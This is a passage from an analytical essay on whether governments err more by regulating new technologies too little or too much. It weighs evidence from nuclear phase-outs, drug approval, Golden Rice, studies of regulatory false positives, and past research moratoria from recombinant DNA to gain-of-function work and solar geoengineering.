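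The two Japanese figures differ by a factor of nine because they measure different things. Japan replaced its reactors mostly with gas, which causes far fewer deaths than coal, so the extra fuel it burned killed about 2,300 people. The 21,000 are people Japan might have saved by keeping its reactors and closing coal plants, which it had not planned to do on that scale. The smaller figure better measures the deaths the shutdown caused through air pollution, but it leaves out any deaths from higher electricity prices. *Nuclear Shutdown Led To More Deaths Than Accident, Says Report* (Dalton, 2019) describes research by the Institute of Labor Economics which found that higher prices led people to use less power, and that the resulting deaths significantly outnumbered those from the accident.

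According to Grist, closing Germany's reactors did harm even if wind and solar power grew enough to fill the gap, as the policy's defenders often argue. Had the reactors kept running, the same wind and solar plants would have displaced coal and gas. In the same article, Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, says this line of study is too narrow and its question fairly obvious.

The climate harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out shrank over time. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries built to resemble it. After the phase-out began, Germany's fossil fuel emissions fell more slowly than the comparison group's, but the gap had closed by 2023. The annual toll from pollution may have shrunk too, in which case multiplying an early year's deaths by the length of the phase-out would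 overstate the total.

### Human challenge trials for covid vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate half of a large group and wait for enough people to catch the disease by chance. In a human challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose, so they can get an answer much faster and from a small group. Korzekwa thinks challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The first challenge trial of a covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

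This estimate is rough, and it assumes more than a faster trial. Vaccination in early 2021 was limited by how many doses factories could make, so approving a vaccine a month earlier would have saved a full month only if production had also started a month earlier. Challenge trials also use young, healthy volunteers, and too few to reveal rare side effects. Regulators would still have wanted evidence on older people, who were most at risk from covid.

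Whether the trials were safe enough depends on how much risk a volunteer may accept for the sake of strangers. A healthy 20-year-old faced a very small chance of dying from covid, and people take larger risks to climb mountains or donate a kidney. But doctors in 2020 had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and nobody knew much about the long-term effects.

To run a trial on people, researchers need permission from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. The standards these boards apply grew partly out of public anger at early challenge trials. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. But the boards had never completely ruled out challenge trials. Korzekwa counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, involving 25 pathogens.

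Permission alone also might not have been enough. Korzekwa expects that if Pfizer had broken the rules by infecting volunteers, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. A company with permission would have been safer, but could still have worried about headlines if a volunteer died. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West.

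### Golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries where families eat little besides rice. Swiss and German scientists announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved it for general planting until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there halted planting in 2024.

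In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published the best-known estimate of the loss from delaying Golden Rice, about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone over roughly a decade. They treated the rice as available from the early 2000s and inferred that, because governments had forgone such large benefits, they must have seen large costs in approving it. This inference holds only if governments had a finished crop to approve.

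The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the main obstacle to Golden Rice was plant breeding. The 2000 version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers grew, and the resulting plants yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine field trials. Indian researchers later found that in one line the inserted gene had disrupted one of the plant's own genes and stunted its growth.

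The critics are right about the early years, so the 1.4 million overestimates the harm done by regulation. Regulation still did some harm, because rules for modified crops made each field trial slow and expensive. This also slowed breeding, since breeders discover poor yields by planting the crop in fields. Protesters also destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. The rice seems to have been safe enough, as food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States raised no safety objection in 2017 and 2018. The cause of the delay is uncertain, but the people it harmed were small children whose parents had little political influence.

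### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Drug approval has the clearest evidence of both errors, approving a technology too early and holding it back too long. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. By the time the maker withdrew it in 1961, it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many with severely shortened limbs. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company for better safety data and never approved the drug.

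Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after the law. He attributed the fall to the law and concluded that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Around the same time William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that many more drugs had reached British patients first, a difference that became known as the drug lag.

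Peltzman projected the earlier trend forward and treated the shortfall as the law's effect. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, which had not passed the same law, though it fell less steeply. Something besides the law must have contributed. Perhaps chemists had already found the easier drugs, or thalidomide had made companies everywhere more careful. The comparison between countries is better evidence that regulation caused part of the delay.

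Wardell's most striking example was practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, which he estimated could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Wardell was probably right that it could save thousands of lives, since related drugs turned out to prevent deaths after heart attacks. But the example is uncomfortable because practolol was also dangerous enough to withdraw.

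Thalidomide is also weaker support for the 1962 law than people often assume. Kelsey held the drug back under a 1938 law that already required evidence of safety. The 1962 law mainly added a requirement for evidence of effectiveness, and thalidomide was an effective sedative. One can therefore accept that the safety review prevented a disaster and still think that the later rules did more harm than good.

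### Blame for approving, silence for blocking

Korzekwa describes an incentive that would produce errors like these. The public blames regulators when something they approve goes badly, but gives them little credit when it goes well and rarely holds them responsible for failing to approve something good. If a regulator considers a death from an approved drug ten times as bad as a death that an unapproved drug would have prevented, they will reject a drug that saves nine lives for each one it takes.

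Kelsey received a medal from President Kennedy for stopping thalidomide. An official who approved a heart drug two years early would probably not get one, even though that decision might have saved more people. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of German voters supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes makes the related point that people can easily picture an accident, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

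The incentive weakens when the people harmed by a delay know who they are. Americans with AIDS, unlike children short of vitamin A, were able to protest. They did so outside the FDA's headquarters in the late 1980s, and the agency later created faster routes to approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

Companies don't always object to delays that hurt the public either. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the AI Impacts cases is who could have captured the gains. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can charge for. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from selling vaccines two months sooner, because demand was not going to disappear. The actual incentive could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Some private incentive did exist, since Korzekwa thinks switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens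 of billions of dollars a year. But where nobody stood to profit by hurrying, part of the delay would have happened without regulation, so estimates that attribute all of it to regulation are too high.

Established firms may even welcome strict rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that since the printing press, lawmakers have repeatedly reacted to new technologies with hasty laws that large incumbents then shape to their own advantage. The fossil fuel donations that Makarin and colleagues found fit this account, although those incumbents were a rival industry.

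Fear of blame does not explain why officials were far too slow to restrict asbestos and PCBs. The difference may be that companies could sell asbestos, PCBs and CFCs without approval, so these products stayed on the market until officials took on an established industry. A drug or a reactor needs a licence, so it stays off the market until officials act. If that is right, delaying a new technology until an agency approves it would make officials less likely to leave a harmful product on the market, but more likely to hold back a useful one.

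## Estimating how often governance errs, and in which direction

We cannot calculate an error rate from the cases of late regulation or harmful restraint, because the people who collected them were looking for mistakes. A rate needs a denominator, such as every warning that regulators received or every rule they made, and nobody has a complete list of either. Researchers have tried two partial substitutes. One group checked every case on a long list of supposed overreactions. Another drew a random sample of risks and compared how strictly the United States and Europe regulated them.

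### Checking 88 alleged false positives

While preparing the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's editors asked industry representatives for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched more systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and Hansen and Tickner extended the work in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) for the agency's second volume. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction.

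A few books supplied most of the cases. More than a quarter appear in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which included some scares in which people had exaggerated a real but very small risk.

Hansen and Tickner's definition is stricter. It requires that regulators acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and that later evidence gives "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and last for individual studies.

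| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one hazard and ignored others | 7 | Nuclear power |
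| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted and the risk did not exist | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false positives did not involve restricting a technology. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu, similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They knew of 107 cases by then, including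 six deaths. In the other case, the US Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have more corn planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight to ruin the harvest again. The blight returned but did much less damage.

The other two cases are closer to what critics of precaution have in mind. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. The mechanism apparently doesn't operate in people. The second is food irradiation, which kills bacteria and pests. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and it approved no further uses until the 1980s.

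Hansen and Tickner think that the officials' initial decisions were mostly reasonable given what they knew, and that more research could not have prevented any of the four mistakes. Nobody could have known in 1977 that rats would be the only species to get bladder cancer from saccharin.

They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their count doesn't support this, because four in 88 is the share of complaints about overreaction that held up, not the share of regulations that were unnecessary, and they didn't count false negatives in the same way. The figure of four also depends heavily on the 32 unresolved cases. If regulators acted in all of those and none of the hazards turned out to exist, there would be 36 false positives. That is very unlikely, but the number of confirmed false positives has probably risen above four since 2013, because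 evidence of safety accumulates slowly.

The definition also leaves out most of the harm that restrictions can do, because strict rules against a small but real hazard never count as an error. Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear power as a false positive, partly because critics of the rules ignored its cost and radioactive waste, and partly because the American halt in construction was never an official moratorium. Those are fair reasons under their definition, but they don't address whether burning coal instead killed more people. The 88 cases also don't include the slow approval of useful drugs.

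### Cox's objection, and the evacuation of Times Beach

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied in the same journal that Hansen and colleagues had classed risks as real far too readily. Cox objected, for example, that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, they took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk was real. Criteria like these could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which could also explain why they found only four false positives.

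Times Beach, a small town in Missouri, is a good test of the objection because it is listed as a real risk and the hazard was dioxin. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *NPL Site Narrative for Times Beach*, the town hired a contractor in 1972 and 1973 to spray oil on its unpaved roads to keep the dust down. The oil contained dioxin. In late 1982 the EPA measured up to 127 parts per billion on the roads and the land beside them. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, was concerned about any level above one part per billion. It advised everyone to leave, and the government pledged $33 million to buy the town.

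In 1991 Vernon Houk, the CDC official who had recommended evacuating Times Beach, called the evacuation an overreaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Dioxin Risk at Times Beach Was Low, Official Now Says* reported his new view that dioxin caused cancer only weakly and at high doses, if at all. Studies of the residents had found no significant chronic illness. The clean-up was just starting, at an estimated cost of $200 million.

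Some evidence points the other way. The same contractor had sprayed a horse arena elsewhere in Missouri in 1971. More than 40 horses died there and the owner's six-year-old daughter became seriously ill, according to the EPA's *A Town, a Flood, and Superfund*. In 1997 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the most toxic form of dioxin as carcinogenic to humans.

So the hazard was real and the residents were exposed to it, which is enough to place the case in Hansen and Tickner's category. It is much less clear whether the exposure was large enough to hurt anyone. If it would have given cancer to one resident in a thousand, that would be about two extra cases in a town of 2,242 people, too few for any study to detect among the hundreds of cancers the residents would get anyway. The buyout and clean-up cost $233 million, so preventing those two cases would have cost more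 than $100 million each.

Cox's objection therefore holds here, because the evidence is too weak to support the label "real risk." But the studies were also too small to rule out harm, so Times Beach isn't a false positive either. It belongs with the unresolved cases. Reclassifying cases this way would leave the count of proven false positives at four but make that count much less reassuring.

Researchers also classify cases differently. The sociologist Allan Mazur looked back at 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, describes an alarm about weedkiller on cranberries as false, but Hansen and Tickner class the 1959 cranberry scare as unresolved.

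Mazur's figures suggest that roughly four in ten prominent warnings in that period were wrong, but they don't show how often regulators acted on the wrong ones. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more likely to be valid than those from government officials or campaign groups. The amount of newspaper coverage a warning received made no difference. If that pattern still holds, regulators could make fewer errors of both kinds by paying more attention to where a warning came from.

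### A random sample of 100 risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues chose their cases more carefully in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They gathered about 400 published lists of risks, merged the duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently judged whether the United States or Europe had the stricter rules on each risk. They scored a year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they couldn't tell.

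The average over all risks and years was very close to zero. Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout on 33 risks, although the researchers found no information about either side's rules for 12 of those. Europe was always stricter on 11 risks and the United States on 9. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14, and the pattern was more complicated for the remaining 12.

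David Vogel's *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* describes how views on which risks are politically acceptable have shifted on both sides of the Atlantic since the mid-1980s. In a later book, Vogel argued that Europe became stricter than the United States around 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reply in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that Vogel relied on prominent cases, and that Europe overtook the United States on only 5 per cent of the risks in the random sample. Genetically modified food fits Vogel's account, but mad cow disease doesn't, because American rules on British beef and on blood donors were stricter than European ones.

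Vogel answers that important risks should count for more than trivial ones, which is a reasonable objection to a study that weights every risk equally. However, Wiener and colleagues point out that tobacco and fine particles in the air, arguably the two deadliest risks in either book, had stricter rules in the United States after 1990.

The study can't show whether either side was right, since two equally negligent governments would score zero. It also covers only rules on paper, so a law like Britain's asbestos regulations of 1931 would count as strict despite the lack of prosecutions. Still, 67 of the 100 risks had stricter rules on one side of the Atlantic at some point. Unless Americans and Europeans faced different conditions or wanted different levels of safety, at least one side must have been wrong about each of those risks at the time. Errors of some size are therefore probably common,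 but the scores don't show whether the stricter side did too much or the other side too little.

Strictness also varies within a single jurisdiction. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 EU laws and court decisions. Lawmakers did not consistently follow the European Commission's guidance on when to take precautions. Courts were more consistent and generally asked for plausible evidence of a hazard. An overall error rate for "governance" would therefore average over officials who require very different amounts of evidence before they act.

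### Errors that nobody records

A collection of disasters can mislead badly. Suppose regulators receive 1,000 warnings, 200 about real hazards and 800 unfounded. They act on 120 of the real ones and 80 of the unfounded ones.

| | Regulators act | Regulators do not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 120 | 80 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Unfounded warning | 80 (false positives) | 720 | 800 |
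| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The regulators make the right decision about 840 of the 1,000 warnings. They miss 80 real hazards, which is 40 per cent of the total, and impose 80 unnecessary regulations, which is 40 per cent of all the regulations they impose. A historian who collects disasters will find the missed hazards but not the unnecessary regulations, so the regulators will seem to err only by regulating too little. The historian's record will also omit the 120 hazards that regulators dealt with in time, because no disaster followed.

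Looking for unnecessary regulations would only partly correct this. A missed hazard eventually produces evidence by making people ill, but a restriction that keeps a harmless product out of use also prevents people from collecting the data that would prove it harmless. The four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted are unusual because evidence continued to accumulate anyway. The next flu season passed without a pandemic, people went on eating saccharin, researchers kept feeding irradiated food to animals, and the blight came back in a milder form.

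If researchers could prove that a regulation was unnecessary in only one case out of twenty, they would find 4 of the 80 unnecessary regulations in the example. They could then easily conclude that false negatives outnumber false positives by 20 to 1 when the true ratio is 1 to 1. They would also find four if only five such regulations existed and four were easy to prove, so they couldn't tell from the count alone which situation they were in.

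Technologies that nobody built are even harder to count. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people often misread why technologies were abandoned because they assume the technologies would never have worked. One example is the mechanised sawmill, which people in England neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned it. A search for excessive regulations would miss this case because there was no regulation. Where an unbuilt technology might have been dangerous, the missing record could equally hide a disaster that somebody prevented.

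How often regulators err in each direction matters less than how much harm the errors do. If the regulators in the example delayed every technology that attracted a warning, they would catch the 80 hazards they had been missing but also hold up 720 more harmless technologies. That is nine harmless technologies for every extra hazard, so the policy is worthwhile only if missing a hazard does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as holding up a harmless technology. The delays must also remove the hazards rather than postpone them.

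The first of the five claims, that societies err mainly by doing too little, is therefore unproven if it means that they err this way more often. It is more plausible if it means that these errors do more damage, given how many people asbestos and leaded petrol harmed. But any comparison of damage must also include the deaths from coal that more nuclear power might have prevented, and even the lower estimates of those run into the millions.

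### When an old case is evidence about a new technology

Even a perfectly measured record would mostly describe chemicals, medicines, foods and machines. Using it to judge a new technology assumes that the causes of those past failures will affect the new technology too. Whether they will depends on what the old and new cases have in common, particularly whether people can reverse the harm, how long the harm takes to show, and whether small accidents come before large ones.

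| Case | Can people reverse it? | Delay before harm shows | Do small accidents come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | They can strip buildings, but cannot repair scarred lungs | 10 to 40 years | Yes, among factory workers |
| CFCs | No, the gases stay in the air for decades or longer | Decades | No obvious injuries before the ozone loss |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Officials can stop the programme, but cannot undo an injection | Weeks | Yes, as scattered cases of nerve disease |
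| Civil aviation | Airlines can ground a faulty model | Usually none | Yes, single crashes and near misses |

The harm from a late decision depends on how easily the effects can be reversed. Removing the warning label from saccharin was easy once scientists understood the rat studies, whereas CFCs remained in the atmosphere for decades after production ended. If a new technology can copy itself or spread in the wild, cases in which a regulator withdrew a product are poor evidence that late action will be good enough. Delays can be hard to reverse too, for instance when the engineers who know how to build something retire.

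The longer a harm takes to appear, the more people are exposed before anyone notices. If a million people a year start using a product, about 170,000 will have started if the harm appears after two months, and 20 million if it appears after 20 years. Officials stopped the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme within months of starting it. The record on asbestos therefore gives reason to worry about a new material that people will breathe in for decades, but little reason to worry about a machine that either works or visibly breaks on its first day.

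Small accidents give regulators practice and the public a reason to support them. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study one crash at a time and change the rules before the next. AI Impacts defines a "warning sign" as any event that raises concern about a threat to humanity's survival, whether or not it is itself a global catastrophe. A technology whose first serious accident could be a global catastrophe may not produce such signs in time, in which case aviation's good record would not carry over to it. Early accidents also help only if somebody responds to them. Asbestos made workers sick from the start, but the authorities did little for decades.

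These comparisons would be most useful early in a technology's development, when they are hardest to make. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the technology is still changing at that stage, so anyone comparing a prototype with asbestos or aircraft has to guess what the finished product will be like. In 1930, for example, the most relevant past cases for CFCs would have been other refrigerants, many of them poisonous or flammable, and that comparison would have favoured CFCs.

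Institutions also change. Lucy Deane reported on asbestos in 1898, long before most countries had an environmental agency or required safety tests for new drugs. A failure from that time is good evidence about the present only if its cause still exists, as companies' incentive to dispute bad news probably does.

Stricter relevance criteria also leave fewer cases to learn from. If only five past technologies resemble a new one in all three respects, and governments handled three of them badly, the estimated failure rate is 60 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if nobody chose the cases because they went wrong.

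## Checking whether governance improves during a delay

The third of the five claims is that governance will improve enough during a delay to matter. We can test this fairly directly by looking at what people stopped during past delays, what they did in the meantime, and which rules were new by the end. New rules alone don't confirm the claim, because officials might have written them without a delay, or written them badly. But a delay fails the test if it ends with the same rules and knowledge it began with.

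### Three kinds of moratorium

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve moratoria, seven from diplomacy and five from science and technology, and sorts them by purpose. In a risk-management moratorium, people suspend an activity while they study its dangers and work out controls. In a principled-conflict moratorium, opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its risks, but accept a temporary halt because they lack the support for a ban. In a bargaining moratorium, negotiators avoid tempting moves that could wreck the talks, such as testing nuclear weapons while negotiating a test ban.

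Only a risk-management moratorium needs governance to improve in order to succeed, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind a moratorium is. Five of the twelve cases were mixtures. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set all commercial catch limits to zero, partly because population data were uncertain, and promised to reassess the decision after a scientific report in 1990. The report found that whalers could hunt some stocks sustainably under quotas. Members opposed to whaling then insisted on new management procedures first and kept blocking attempts to lift the moratorium, so the scientists' completed review made almost no difference.

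American governance of embryo and fetal research went wrong in another way. It improved within a year, but the new review procedure later blocked research. In 1974 Congress suspended federal funding for four months while a commission studied the ethics. After the commission reported, the health department issued regulations in 1975 and lifted the moratorium. The regulations required an ethics board to review proposals, but the board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them. Without a board, researchers could not get approval, and in 1985 Congress turned the accidental halt into a legal prohibition that lasted until 1993.

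### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The best evidence for the third claim comes from the pause on recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and a committee of other eminent scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment. Broadly, the first would have made bacteria produce new toxins or resist antibiotics, and the second would have inserted DNA from animal tumour viruses into them. The committee wanted time to evaluate the hazards or find ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but all complied.

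In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group with safety measures, many of which laboratories already used for highly infectious germs. They then ended most of the pause, over the objections of a minority. The pause continued only for experiments that used DNA from very dangerous organisms or more than 10 litres of culture.

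The full pause lasted only seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, took another 16 months to issue detailed guidelines, and scientists worked under the provisional rules from Asilomar in the meantime. So most of the rule-writing happened after research had resumed. NIH chose guidelines over binding regulations because it could issue them quickly and change them easily. It began revising them within months, as evidence grew that the risks were lower than scientists had feared. Other federal agencies and most private biotechnology firms also adopted the guidelines.

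Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, attributes this success to a two-step strategy of containment. People can safely lift a precautionary halt only if they can study the hazard separately from the use that might do harm. Guttinger gives the example of the old ban on using electronic devices during take-off and landing. Aircraft makers could test the devices for interference on a parked plane with no passengers, without risking a crash. Recombinant DNA allowed the same separation, since researchers could work in sealed laboratories with bacteria bred to die outside them. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory, fed the bacteria to mice and found no infection. Guttinger thinks heritable genome editing does not allow this separation.

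The mouse experiment could not have taken place during the pause, because Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer that sort of work. The pause produced an agreed way to do such work safely, and scientists then learned how large the hazard was by going ahead with it.

This case is limited evidence because the hazard turned out to be small, so the rules never had to contain a truly dangerous organism. The safety protocols also dealt only with accidents and not with deliberate misuse, as Herzog and Parson point out. Still, the guidelines have lasted nearly 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace them.

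### Gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other germ new properties, such as the ability to infect a new host. In 2011 two teams, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, announced that they had made a deadly bird flu virus transmissible between mammals. After an outcry, 39 leading flu researchers declared a sixty-day moratorium in January 2012 and later extended it to about a year.

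The researchers used the pause badly. When they resumed work in early 2013, NIH had not finished its risk assessment, and neither the United States nor most other countries had adopted specific rules. Herzog and Parson conclude that the researchers, judging by their statements, saw public fear as the main problem and the pause as a chance to calm it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson called the pause an "academic exercise of self-justification".

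A second pause began in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. This time the government imposed it, by withholding money for gain-of-function studies on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected about two dozen experiments. Officials expected it to last a year, but NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended it after 38 months. During the pause, a federal advisory board held public meetings and considered a lengthy commissioned study of the risks and benefits. The health department also wrote a framework under which a special group would review the riskiest proposals before anyone funded them.

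That improved on the department's earlier review, adopted in 2013, which had covered only certain bird flu experiments, but the improvement was modest for three years' work. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a news report from the day the pause ended, reports that some experts thought the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. In an undated statement, NIH reported that the group had reviewed two proposals.

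The settlement did not last either. The government wrote a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025, before that policy had been tested, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, which took them more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy in July. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek any of seven outcomes, or have a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. Research that might fall into these categories needs a recommendation from a new independent body, which should decide within 90 days where practicable.

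NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition of such work in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Wain-Hobson (2026) largely approves of it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, expects the ban to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

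The policy creates some capacity that the 2017 framework lacked. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern, and it must report publicly each year. But the 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews, and they have not finished doing so. *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Huxiu, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

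The United States produced at least six sets of rules between 2012 and 2026, and officials in 2017 and 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about similar experiments. Covid, whose origin people still dispute, changed the politics. Also, unlike with recombinant DNA, nobody can measure the main risk by running a few safe experiments. Suppose each of 24 laboratories has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of letting a pandemic virus escape. Over three years the expected number of escapes is 24 × 3 × 0.001, or about 0.07. Three years without an escape would be likely even if the risk was real, so officials would learn almost nothing from a clean record, and even less from three years in which the laboratories did no such work.

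### Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1999 to 2004

The European Union already had a cautious system, under a 1990 directive, for approving genetically modified (GM) crops. In June 1999 twelve member states, enough to block any approval, announced they would suspend further authorisations until the EU had stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing GM ingredients through the food chain. The EU's official position was that no moratorium ever existed.

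This delay succeeded if the test is whether new rules followed. In 2001 and 2003 the EU adopted the laws its members had asked for, and approvals restarted in 2004. Consumers who wanted to avoid GM food could now check the label. But the dispute continued, and a decade later nine states were still blocking cultivation.

Herzog and Parson give several reasons why the halt did not resolve the argument about risk. Opponents had objections besides risk, including distrust of large agricultural companies, and they didn't trust the expert body that assessed the crops. Because the EU never admitted to a moratorium, nobody could openly use it to learn more. Several scientific reviews had concluded that GM crops carried risks similar to those of conventional ones, but they changed few minds. The halt may have helped more crudely, by wearing both sides out until they would consider a compromise.

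That compromise came in 2015, when the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as planning or farm policy. Seventeen of the 28 soon did so for their whole territory. This was arguably an improvement, since governments no longer had to present a disagreement about farming as one about safety. But it came 16 years after the halt began, and better evidence about the crops contributed little to it.

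| Delay | What stopped | Work done meanwhile | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Experts ranked the risks and matched them with safety measures | Provisional rules, then NIH guidelines in 1976 |
| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | Gain-of-function work on one flu virus | Meetings, mostly among insiders | None specific to the work in most countries |
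| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | About two dozen experiments | Public meetings and a risk study | A special review, replaced twice since |
| EU approval of GM crops, 1999–2004 | New authorisations | Legislation | Stricter assessment, labelling and tracing |

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight into space, for example from a mist of droplets in the upper atmosphere. Some methods might work within about a year and cost very little compared with cutting emissions. They would do nothing about ocean acidification, and could change rainfall in ways that are hard to predict.

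No treaty bars research, but Herzog and Parson counted 18 proposals for a moratorium. They also found that funders, under pressure from both sides, had avoided committing to research programmes. Scientists struggled to carry out planned outdoor experiments. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon tethered a kilometre up. A Harvard group hoped to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. In 2021 Sweden's space agency called off a preliminary flight, which would have released nothing, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

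This delay prevents people from meeting the condition for ending it. Opponents objected that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, but nobody could show that without experiments. Scientists have still learned a good deal from computer models and volcanoes. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its sulphur cooled the Earth by roughly half a degree for a year or so. But a single eruption is brief, so it provides little evidence about the effects of decades of spraying.

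The risk from a kilogram of dust is trivial. Opponents have a better argument, which is that research creates momentum as scientists build careers on it and politicians come to count on it instead of cutting emissions. Small experiments can't resolve that concern. Herzog and Parson take it seriously but find its stronger versions too vague to be persuasive. They suggest that research programmes include fixed points at which somebody must decide whether to continue.

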